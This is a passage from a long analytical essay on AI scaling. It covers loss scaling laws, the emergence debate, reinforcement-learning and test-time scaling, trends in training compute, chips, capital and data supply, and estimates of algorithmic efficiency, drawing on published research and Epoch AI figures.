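That would look much like a Moore's Law for error, but it depends on continued spending. If compute only doubled each year, the reducible loss would fall by about 10% a year under the published constants.

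Falling hardware prices cover only a small part of the growth. If the compute that a dollar buys grows 1.5x a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, fivefold growth in compute requires 3.3 times as much money every year. Over the 2.8 years of one halving, the cost of a training run would rise about 30-fold. Moore's Law was different in this respect, because a chip buyer got more transistors for the same price. (The chip manufacturers, of course, did have to spend more and more.)

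*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) compared computing figures from 1,058 papers with benchmark results. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the compute a model used grew with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate took 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 times the compute. Statistical theory suggested that a fourth power, or 16 times the compute, might be achievable. The relation was loose, as compute explained 43% of the differences in performance and the exponent could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 14.

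"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" used a power law to project that lowering the ImageNet error from 11.5% to 5% would take 100,000 times as much compute and cost about $100 billion. An exponential curve fitted the past data about equally well but put the cost at $10 quintillion (10<sup>19</sup> dollars), 100 million times as much. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the choice of formula.

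Thompson and colleagues concluded that progress along the same lines was rapidly becoming unsustainable. That was premature as a prediction about budgets. A frontier training run now costs around $500 million, hundreds of times the $1 million or so that they estimated for the best image model of the time. Their point about the exponent still applies, because the exponent is why developers needed such budgets.

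### How stable the rule is

The first test for a law is that it concerns a fixed quantity, and loss largely meets it. Anyone with access to a model can calculate its loss on a given text. But the result depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so Kaplan and colleagues point out that the constants in their formulas have no fundamental meaning. Losses from models with different vocabularies are not directly comparable.

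It is less clear that the rule itself is stable. Hestness and colleagues found that design changes did not affect the exponent, but *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cites later cases in which the exponent changed with how researchers prepared the data or how the network learned. It also cites work suggesting that the formula's shape may result from considering too few alternatives when fitting the data. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their results at high compute and left it out of the formula.

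A close fit to past training runs is weak evidence that a scaling formula will extrapolate well. *Skaling* (2026) compares Chinchilla's formula with one in which the effects of model size and data are linked. On one large collection of runs, both formulas accounted for more than 99% of the variation in loss. But when they were used to predict the loss of models larger than those in the fit, the newer formula's error was a third as large. For the most distant predictions on that collection, the two did about equally well.

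The Chinchilla experiment is better evidence, because it tested a prediction on a model that wasn't part of the fit. One of the three sets of experiments behind the prediction used at most 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per run, and Chinchilla used about 190 times that. But Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at that scale, Chinchilla and Gopher. The result confirmed that Gopher was too large for its data, but it did not establish that the exponent is exactly 0.154. The largest runs today use well over 100 times Chinchilla's compute.

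### Why error might follow a power law

A law is easier to trust beyond the range where it was measured if people know why it holds. The leading hypothesis, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, is that the power law comes from the training data. In a simplified version, a text contains many separate patterns, a few common and most rare. The frequency of the *k*-th most common pattern is proportional to 1/*k*<sup>2</sup>. A model that has learned the *n* most common patterns still fails on the rest, whose combined frequency is roughly proportional to 1/*n*. To make a tenth as many errors, it has to learn ten times as many patterns, and each new one is rarer than the last.

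A rival explanation is geometric. Photographs, for example, may vary in only a limited number of ways, so they lie close to a surface with *d* dimensions inside the much larger space of possible images. Halving the distance between neighbouring examples on that surface takes 2<sup>*d*</sup> times as many examples. This also makes error fall as a power law, very slowly if *d* is large. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) argues that this cannot be the whole explanation. It reports scaling laws in models trained on random walks (sequences of steps between the points of a network), which have no obvious surface of this kind.

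Other researchers look for the cause inside the model. Neural networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the features interfere with each other. If the features' directions are roughly random in *m* dimensions, their average squared overlap is 1/*m*, so doubling the network's width halves the interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes simulations by Liu and colleagues in which the loss falls as 1/*m*, but notes that the exponent changes when some features are much more common than others. It adds that nobody has shown that this mechanism controls the loss of a whole network. According to *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), the exponent in a simple model depends on the statistics of the data only when there is no superposition.

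The disagreement matters for forecasting. If the exponent comes from the data, better network designs may only shift the curve, as Hestness and colleagues observed. If it comes from how networks learn, someone could find a method with a steeper curve. Older statistical theory predicts exponents of 0.5 or 1 in idealised settings. With an exponent of 0.5, halving the error in next-word prediction would take 4 times the data instead of 39,000. No one can rule out such a discovery from the curves alone, and it would make all forecasts of progress based on the present exponent far too low.

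### From loss to skills

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not show which tasks a future model could do. By the published formula, Chinchilla's loss should have been about 3% lower than Gopher's (the re-fit gives about 1%). Yet its average score was 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU and 10.7 higher on BIG-bench, a collection of varied language tasks. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

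In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If many important abilities are emergent, a smooth law for loss is little help in predicting what the next model will be able to do.

Critics replied that the scoring produced many of the jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, a model gets each one right independently with probability *p*, and the benchmark gives credit only if all ten are right. The score is then *p*<sup>10</sup>. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the score goes from 0.1% to 3%, and the model seems to lack the ability. At 0.9 the score is 35%, and at 0.99 it is 90%. A score that gave credit for each correct token would have shown the underlying skill improving steadily.

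This probably doesn't explain every case. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, finds that smoother scores remove some jumps but not others. In some experiments, researchers trained the same model several times from different random starting weights, and the results fell into two groups, one clearly better at the task than the other. An average over many runs could rise gradually as models grow, even though each run either gets the ability or doesn't. Forecasters could then estimate the chance that a model of a given size will have an ability, but couldn't predict whether the next one will.

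Shah and colleagues base their safety planning on the assumption that general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. This assumption is weaker than a scaling law, and they assume nothing about how fast progress will be each year, because automated research might make the inputs grow much faster. The evidence on emergence is compatible with their assumption, since a jump in one skill need not be a jump in general ability.

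### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

The formulas so far concern pre-training. Developers now also spend large amounts of compute on reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good outputs. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 processor-hours to find out how performance depends on it. In most of their experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured the share it solved among 1,000 problems that they had held back. A power law fitted the results less reliably than an S-curve:

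*R* = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*R*<sub>max</sub> − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*s*</sup>)

*R* is the share of problems solved after *C* units of compute, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the share at the start and *R*<sub>max</sub> is the ceiling. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *s* sets the steepness of the curve. If a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, and *s* is 1, it solves 40% of problems at *C*<sub>mid</sub>, 56% at ten times that compute and 59.6% at a hundred times.

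At high compute, this formula behaves much like Hoffmann's, because the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks approximately as a power law. The important difference is that developers can change *R*<sub>max</sub>, which depends on the training method and the model, but not *E*, which reflects the unpredictability of text. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and larger models had higher ceilings. Some methods that were ahead at low compute had lower ceilings and fell behind as compute increased. A flattening curve therefore shows that one method is nearing its limit, but a better method may still have plenty of room to improve.

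Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that most runs never reach the plateau, so a simpler rule, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, fits about as well. With either rule, predictions for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute used in the fit, which is only about five months of growth if compute grows fivefold a year. Predictions for coding and planning were more erratic.

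Reinforcement learning also started from a small base. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From that level, a developer can increase reinforcement learning compute 27-fold before it matches pre-training. This allows a few years of unusually fast growth, after which it can grow no faster than the total compute budget. Extending the trend from those years would therefore overestimate later growth.

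Developers can also let a finished model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, up to a point that depends on the task, after which the returns drop sharply. So if going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens adds eight percentage points, going from 10,000 to 100,000 would add roughly eight more, provided the model hasn't passed that point.

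Additional reasoning often did not improve accuracy on questions that depend mainly on knowing facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote over eight times as many reasoning tokens at its higher settings with almost no change in accuracy. Longer reasoning can even lower accuracy, because models sometimes abandon a correct answer, as *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) documents. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), researchers made models keep reasoning by repeatedly adding "Wait" to their reasoning, and accuracy rose at first, then fell. Having the models reason along several separate paths gave consistently better results.

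## How fast training compute and training data have grown

We can use a scaling law to predict when models will reach a given level of performance only if we also know how fast compute and data will grow. Estimates of training compute go back to the 1950s and show very rapid growth since 2012, mostly because companies spent more. Estimates of training data are much sparser, partly because it is unclear what to count.

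### Forecasting 2025 from the trend of 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. The chart behind this claim, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, starts with AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained in less than a week on two graphics processors, and ends with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. The original wording, preserved by the forecasting project AI Impacts, gave doubling times of 3.5 months for training compute and 18 months for Moore's Law, which OpenAI later corrected to 3.4 months and two years. At the two-year rate, compute would have grown only 7-fold.

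Training compute grew far more slowly before 2010. Sevilla and colleagues found that it doubled about every 20 months, but this estimate rests on only 19 systems, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 29 months. OpenAI also found a doubling time of about two years for its own set of older systems, and noticed that booms and busts in AI funding had little visible effect on compute growth. For the years after 2010, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of six months for ordinary models. They treated 16 unusually large models from late 2015 onwards as a separate group, whose compute doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months. They admit that they picked this group by intuition and found a statistical rule for it afterwards.

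Extending OpenAI's trend to 2025 gives a forecast that is far too high. AlexNet took about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP in 2012. Doubling every 3.4 months over the 150 months to mid-2025 means 44 doublings, or about 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. The largest known training run at that time was for xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains public databases on AI development, estimates that it took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so the forecast is 20,000 times too high. OpenAI also described the trend as tenfold growth each year. This rounded rate is only slightly slower than a doubling every 3.4 months, but it lowers the forecast by a factor of six, to about 3,000 times Epoch AI's estimate.

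The simplest explanation for the shortfall is cost. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. At the same prices, a run 20,000 times as large would have cost about $10 trillion. In 2018, OpenAI put the world's hardware budget at $1 trillion a year and warned that cost would eventually limit the trend. It thought the trend could last several more years but made no forecast for 2025.

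Growth slowed at about the time the post appeared. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, whereas OpenAI's trend implied more than 500 times as much. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments used little of the hardware already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters. AlphaGo Zero was also an odd end point for a trend, because most of its compute went into simulating the games that produced its training data. Including it and a related program makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

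By contrast, the trend that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to large models gives too low a forecast. Their line stood at 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in early 2022 and doubles every 9.9 months, so it reaches about 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> by mid-2025, roughly one thirty-fifth of the compute used for Grok 4. The comparison is a little unfair, since the line runs through the middle of a group and Grok 4 was the largest model of its time. Sevilla and colleagues had also warned that the slow rate might be noise. Still, two careful analyses of overlapping data give forecasts for 2025 that differ by a factor of about 700,000.

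Training compute grew a billionfold in the 12.5 years from AlexNet to Grok 4, or 5.2x a year. This is close to the 5x a year that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports for frontier language models since 2020. In 2024, Epoch AI had recommended a baseline of 4x to 5x a year. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, that baseline gives between 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for mid-2025, and the estimate for Grok 4 falls inside the range. But this comparison tests the baseline on only a little more than a year of new data. An estimate using only data from before GPT-3 would have put growth between 3.2x and 6.9x a year, depending on which models were counted. At those rates, GPT-4's compute in 2023 would have been between 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a range that includes the usual estimate of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

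### Better chips and bigger budgets

A developer can increase training compute by using faster chips, using more of them or running them for longer. Epoch AI estimated how fast each of these grew, using 63 models released since 2018 that ranked among the ten largest when they appeared. Each year, chip speed grew 1.41x, the number of chips 1.69x and the length of training runs 1.53x. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for just over a quarter.

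Performance per dollar is a better figure to compare with Moore's Law than speed per chip, because faster chips have also become more expensive. It is also closer to what Moore had in mind. Using sales of 24 kinds of AI chip, Epoch AI calculated that performance per dollar rose about 49% a year after inflation between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Over a longer period, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance. That is 37 times the performance per dollar in nine years, which is also about 49% a year.

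The cost of a training run, meanwhile, grows 3.5x a year according to Epoch AI. Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in cost leaves the part that buyers got for free:

| | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5x | 3,100x |
| Money spent on a run | 3.5x | 530x |
| Compute per dollar | 1.4x | 6x |

The figures cover somewhat different years, but the remainder of 1.4x is close to the measured improvement in chips. Spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth on a logarithmic scale, counting longer runs as spending because they occupy the chips for longer. If budgets had stayed constant, training compute would have doubled about every two years, much as it did before 2010. This Moore-like trend continues, but it now contributes less to the growth in training compute than increased spending does.

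Longer runs can't contribute for much longer. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4x a year since 2020, and calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. A developer who waits can start with better chips and methods and overtake a rival who started earlier. Suppose that a run has to finish on a fixed date, and that starting a year later makes each day of training worth *e*<sup>*g*</sup> times as much. A run of *T* years then achieves an amount proportional to

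*Te*<sup>−*gT*</sup>

which is largest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch's central estimates are 1.35x a year for hardware and 3x for methods, or 4.05x together. So *g* is ln 4.05 ≈ 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, frontier runs reach this length around 2027. Without the gain from longer runs, growth of 5x a year would fall to 3.6x, unless developers bought even more chips to compensate.

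### Huang's Law

Nvidia has its own candidate to succeed Moore's Law. In 2018, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference that the company's graphics processors had sped up molecular simulations 25-fold in five years, compared with 10-fold under Moore's Law. (He was using the popular 18-month version; a two-year doubling gives less than 6-fold.) Journalists named the claim Huang's Law. According to The Chip Letter, a newsletter on the history of computing, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2020 a 317-fold gain on an important class of AI calculations between November 2012 and May 2020. The figure came from Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, and implies a doubling every 11 months.

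Dally later broke down a longer series of speed gains into factors. Between 2012 and 2023, single chips became about 1,000 times faster at running trained models. The last column is calculated from his factors.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler number formats | 16x | 40% |
| More complex instructions | 12.5x | 37% |
| Better manufacturing process | 2.5x | 13% |
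| Skipping calculations that hardly affect the result | 2x | 10% |

Neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic, so designers could replace 32-bit numbers with 16-bit and then 8-bit ones, which take fewer transistors to multiply and less memory to store. Complex instructions multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which spreads the fixed overhead of each instruction over many more calculations. Only the factor of 2.5 came from the manufacturing improvements associated with Moore's Law. Dally's breakdown is for the 1,000-fold gain, but the 317-fold gain covers the first two-thirds of the same period and probably had much the same causes.

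The law therefore compares different kinds of operation. Multiplying 8-bit numbers is less precise than multiplying 32-bit numbers, and much of the gain comes from counting the two as equal. Epoch AI found that 16-bit performance alone grew 32% a year between 2008 and 2025, as The Chip Letter also reports. At that rate, performance grows 21-fold in eleven years. Epoch's figures for performance per dollar avoid the problem by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so switching to numbers with fewer bits does not by itself raise the result.

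Much of the 1,000-fold gain is also hard to repeat. Designers who have cut number formats from 32 bits to 8 can halve them only three more times before reaching a single bit. The journalist Joel Hruska objected in 2020 that manufacturers had been making the easiest improvements, and that nobody should call the trend a law before 2030. The Chip Letter makes the weaker claim that AI chips improve faster than Moore's Law but by less and less over time. That fits the evidence better, but it gives forecasters no rate to use.

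### The largest models and the best ones

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Previously, each whole-number generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the last. Had that pattern continued, GPT-5 would have used around 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, more than 30 times the estimate for GPT-4.5.

The change came from post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models received about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Developers then found ways to train models to reason at length, which made additional post-training productive enough to replace some pre-training. Epoch roughly estimates that a developer using these methods could cut pre-training tenfold and reach the same performance. In Epoch's example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million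 of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old kind. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a larger model, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time than it could spare with competitors close behind.

The largest training run has not always produced the best model, which makes it harder to say which trend in compute matters. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, although the compute of the largest runs was growing fivefold every year. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A forecast based on the largest runs would have predicted a clear lead.

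Epoch expected the older trend to return with GPT-6, because post-training compute had been growing too fast to continue at that rate for more than about a year. This is hard to check because companies keep the figures for their closed models secret. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) whether anyone would use 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for a model before June 2027. At 5x a year, the record should have doubled from Grok 4's level to 10<sup>27</sup> in about five months. Yet an Epoch AI summary that includes survey data from July 2026 still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. Growth may have slowed, or larger runs may have taken place with no published estimate.

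Even the existing estimates are rough. When a company discloses too little about a model, Epoch AI often infers the model's training compute from its benchmark scores, as it did for GPT-4.5. For models whose compute is known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They also can't be used to test whether compute predicts performance, because the method relies on that relationship.

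Spending on compute has not slowed. OpenAI's chips drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that their computing power grew about 17-fold. Roughly half of that computing power served customers in 2025, and most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A company's compute budget can therefore grow quickly while its largest training run grows slowly or not at all.

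### Chips, power and capital

Training runs can't grow faster than the supply of chips indefinitely. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023, and that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5x a year since 2019. If the compute used in the largest run grows 5x a year and the world's AI computing power grows 2.5x, the run's share of the total doubles every year. At that rate, the largest run's share would rise from 1% to 100% in less than seven years. Developers can delay this by training for longer, but only until longer runs stop being useful.

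In 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, chip makers were short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and of advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. The factories that make the processors were not the constraint. Electricity and construction also add delays. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. A site of that size takes about two years to build, so companies have to decide in 2026 how much capacity they will want in 2028.

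Capital is probably the tighter limit. If a run costs $500 million in 2025 and the cost grows 3.5x a year, a run in 2030 would cost about $260 billion. That is about five times the roughly $50 billion that, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending on all its compute in 2026. A run in 2031 would cost more than $900 billion. Moore used the same kind of calculation in 1995 to show that the chip industry's growth had to slow. Epoch nonetheless considers the current trends likely to continue through 2030, which would require investors to keep providing the money. If budgets levelled off, compute would grow only 1.4x or 1.5x a year, the rate that better chips provide.

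### How much text is left

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train Llama 3.1-405B four years later. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a model with 405 billion parameters would have been trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That is 52 times as many as GPT-3, or growth of about 2.6x a year. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, data grows with the square root of compute, so it would grow 2.2x a year if compute grew 5x a year. The faster growth in data would be consistent with developers training smaller models on more text than the rule recommends.

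People don't write new text at anything like this rate. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* cites a study by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, which estimated that there are around 300 trillion tokens of public human text and that language models will have used all of it between 2026 and 2032. This could happen earlier if developers train small models on very large amounts of text. The stock is only 19 times the size of the Llama training set, so a training set growing from that size at 2.2x to 2.6x a year would reach it between late 2027 and early 2028.

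At these growth rates, three times as much usable text would delay the date by little more than a year. Private messages and other unpublished text could also postpone it, but not for long.

Running out of new text would not stop progress at once. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens would lose only about 0.04 to its limited data, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla. More importantly, developers can use the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues measured what repetition is worth in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), for which they trained about 400 models. Their formula is

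*D*′ = *U* + *UR*\*(1 − *e*<sup>−*R*/*R*\*</sup>)

where *U* is the number of different tokens, *R* the number of repetitions after the first pass, and *D*′ the amount of new text that would have been equally useful. The constant *R*\*, which they fitted to the results, is about 15.4. Four passes through a trillion tokens are worth about 3.7 trillion new ones, so a few repetitions cost almost nothing. Sixteen passes are worth 10.6 trillion and forty passes 15.2 trillion. No number of repetitions is worth more than 16.4 trillion. At 2.6x a year, a full 16-fold gain would cover about three years of growth in training sets, and the last part of it would be very inefficient.

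### Data that models make themselves

Developers can also have models generate training data. AlphaGo Zero did this in 2017, using most of its compute to play games against itself. The rules of Go determine who won, so the program could produce as many reliable examples as it had compute for. Mathematics problems with known answers and coding tasks with tests can be checked in a similar way. Developers build such tasks into training environments, where a model attempts them and learns from its scores. An essay on history has no comparable check, so a model trained on its own essays may learn to repeat its mistakes.

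Genewein and colleagues think that training on self-generated experience, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome a shortage of high-quality data relatively smoothly. Epoch AI is less confident, and lists both good pre-training data and training environments among the possible bottlenecks. People have to design environments and check that the scores reward the right thing, which takes time. By one estimate, post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months, and Epoch suggests that its growth may be limited partly by how fast developers can build environments. If so, the skilled work of setting tasks has replaced text as the scarce input.

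By then, "amount of data" could mean several quantities. A developer who makes four passes through a trillion tokens has one trillion different tokens, four trillion processed tokens and the equivalent of 3.7 trillion new ones. Token counts also depend on how a model divides up text, and a page of advertising counts as much as a page of a physics textbook. When models train in environments, the count loses most of its meaning, because a single task can generate any number of attempts. The number, difficulty and variety of tasks may matter more, but none of these has an accepted unit.

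### The two inputs and the five tests

Training compute is better defined than training data, although it is not always clear what to count. In its original description, OpenAI counted every addition or multiplication as one operation regardless of precision, so using faster 8-bit arithmetic raises the total. Estimates usually cover the final training run and leave out earlier experiments. If a large model writes the training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the large one.

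The record for training compute grew about 5x a year on average between 2012 and 2025, but unevenly. It grew 10x or more in several years, and only 50% over one period of more than two years. Moore's Law was also uneven over short periods, but its overall rate held for decades, while compute has kept its present pace for little more than a decade. Predictions from the 2018 trend were off by a factor of thousands, while Epoch's baseline was accurate over about 14 months.

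The cause of this growth is well understood, and it makes the trend less reliable as a law. Companies build larger models because they expect to earn the money back, and no physical or mathematical law fixes how much they will risk next year. The limits on training time (about nine months per run), chip output (growing 2.5x a year) and budgets all suggest that growth of 5x a year will slow. They don't show when, because investors could pay for several more rounds or stop after the next one.

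Data has no agreed unit, and developers publish too little about their training sets to allow a reliable estimate of its growth rate. Human-written text is the only part with a rough limit, and the estimated date by which developers will have used all of it spans six years. In Go, and to some extent in mathematics and programming, developers can use compute to generate training data, so a forecast of compute partly covers data too. In subjects where answers can't be checked automatically, developers still depend on what people have written.

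## Algorithmic efficiency: the same result for less compute

Each year, better network designs and cleaner datasets let developers get more from each operation, a gain that counts of training compute leave out. Researchers can only estimate this gain, not count it directly, and their central estimates for training range from 1.7x to about 9x a year.

### One fixed target

The simplest method is to choose a level of performance and find the least compute that reaches it each year. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, chose the accuracy of AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012. For 79.1% of test pictures, it had the right label among its first five guesses. They retrained most of the well-known later networks, noted when each one matched AlexNet, and calculated

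compute = operations per image × images per pass × passes through the data

Training AlexNet took 90 passes through the training data. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, needed only about four to match its performance, and each pass took half as many operations, so it used 44 times less compute in total. The compute needed therefore halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year. Moore's Law would have given an 11x gain over the whole period.

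The figure of 44 depends rather heavily on training details. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 passes through the training data, and if its designers had stopped there, the same method would have given 30x. Using a smoother schedule for adjusting the later networks' weights often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold. The yearly rate is less sensitive, since 30x still means that the compute needed halved about every 18 months.

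Efficiency improved faster on other tasks. In translation, a new design matched a three-year-old system with 61 times less compute, so the compute required halved every six months. In Go, the compute required fell 8-fold in a year, but a single team was improving its own recent program, and Hernandez and Brown don't treat that rate as comparable.

Measuring progress against a fixed target also leaves out the advances that first made the target reachable. Before 2012, no system could do what AlexNet did, and nobody knows how much compute the older methods would have needed. Hernandez and Brown guess that an earlier game-playing method could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute to reach the level of AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program. They therefore consider 44x an underestimate of algorithmic progress, and think new capabilities probably account for more of that progress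 than reductions in the compute needed for existing ones.

### Estimates from many models

For large language models, retraining every old design up to a modern level would cost far too much. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used published results instead. They took the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to loss and added a yearly bonus to both inputs:

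*L* = *E* + *A*/(*Ne*<sup>*ut*</sup>)<sup>*α*</sup> + *B*/(*De*<sup>*vt*</sup>)<sup>*β*</sup>

Here *t* is the number of years since a reference date, and *u* and *v* are the rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data. A model from a later year counts as if it were larger and had been trained on more text. Since compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, efficiency grows at the rate *u* + *v*.

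"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (Ho et al., 2024) fits a formula for loss to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year. The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.4x to 1.8x a year. Combining the ten best of some 90 versions of the formula hardly changed the median but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. A halving time of 1.5 months would mean a gain of 256x a year. One reason the data can't rule out that rate is that developers adopted better methods and used more compute at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

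Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a single capability score, which they calculated from 179 models' results on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is what additional compute contributes and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, because the methods within a family are the same. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of *e*<sup>Δ*b*/*k*</sup>. With their averages, Δ*b* = 0.297 and *k* = 0.168, this is about 6x a year.

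Because *k* is in the exponent, small errors in it have large effects. The estimate of *k* comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The first two families imply 5x and 4x a year, and the third implies 20x. Including statistical error, the range is 1x to 50x. The team could not explain the third family's result and trusts it less, so 4x to 5x may be a better estimate from this evidence than 6x.

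### Why the estimates disagree

| Source | What stays fixed | Reduction in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7x | not given |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss on standard texts | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.4x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most capable models | Combined benchmark score | 6x | 1x–50x |
| The same, models with the best methods | Combined benchmark score | 9x | 3x–40x |

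The estimates disagree partly because they use different performance targets. A method that helps a model answer science questions may do little to help it predict the next word, so it would raise an estimate based on benchmarks and leave one based on loss almost unchanged. The two benchmark rows also follow different models. The most capable model of a year often leads because it had a large budget, and a smaller model may use better methods.

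Estimates also depend on whether they track the leading developers or those catching up. Suppose one company uses 100 units of compute on a new model, and a year later another company matches it with 5 units by training on the first model's answers, a technique called distillation. The second run looks 20 times as efficient, but it depended on the first company's 100 units. The leader can't do the same, because there is no better model to copy. Catch-up rates can therefore be much higher than the rate of progress at the frontier, which makes them a poor guide to it. *Rosetta Stone* excludes distilled models from its calculation for this kind of reason.

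Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates that each hold the task and the level of performance fixed. His central value is equivalent to 2.5x a year, with a range from 1.5x to 7.5x. He gives most weight to the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it, because he is asking how much work a given stock of chips can do. He counts doing the same task better as efficiency, and reserves "capability" for tasks that AI systems could not do before. Other researchers divide efficiency from capability differently, so two correct estimates of "algorithmic progress" can have different values.

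### Gains that grow with scale

All of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Ho and Besiroglu's team extended its trend from 2014 to 2023 and got a total gain of 22,000x, but warned that it had seen no gain that large in its data and that recent methods might help little at small scale.

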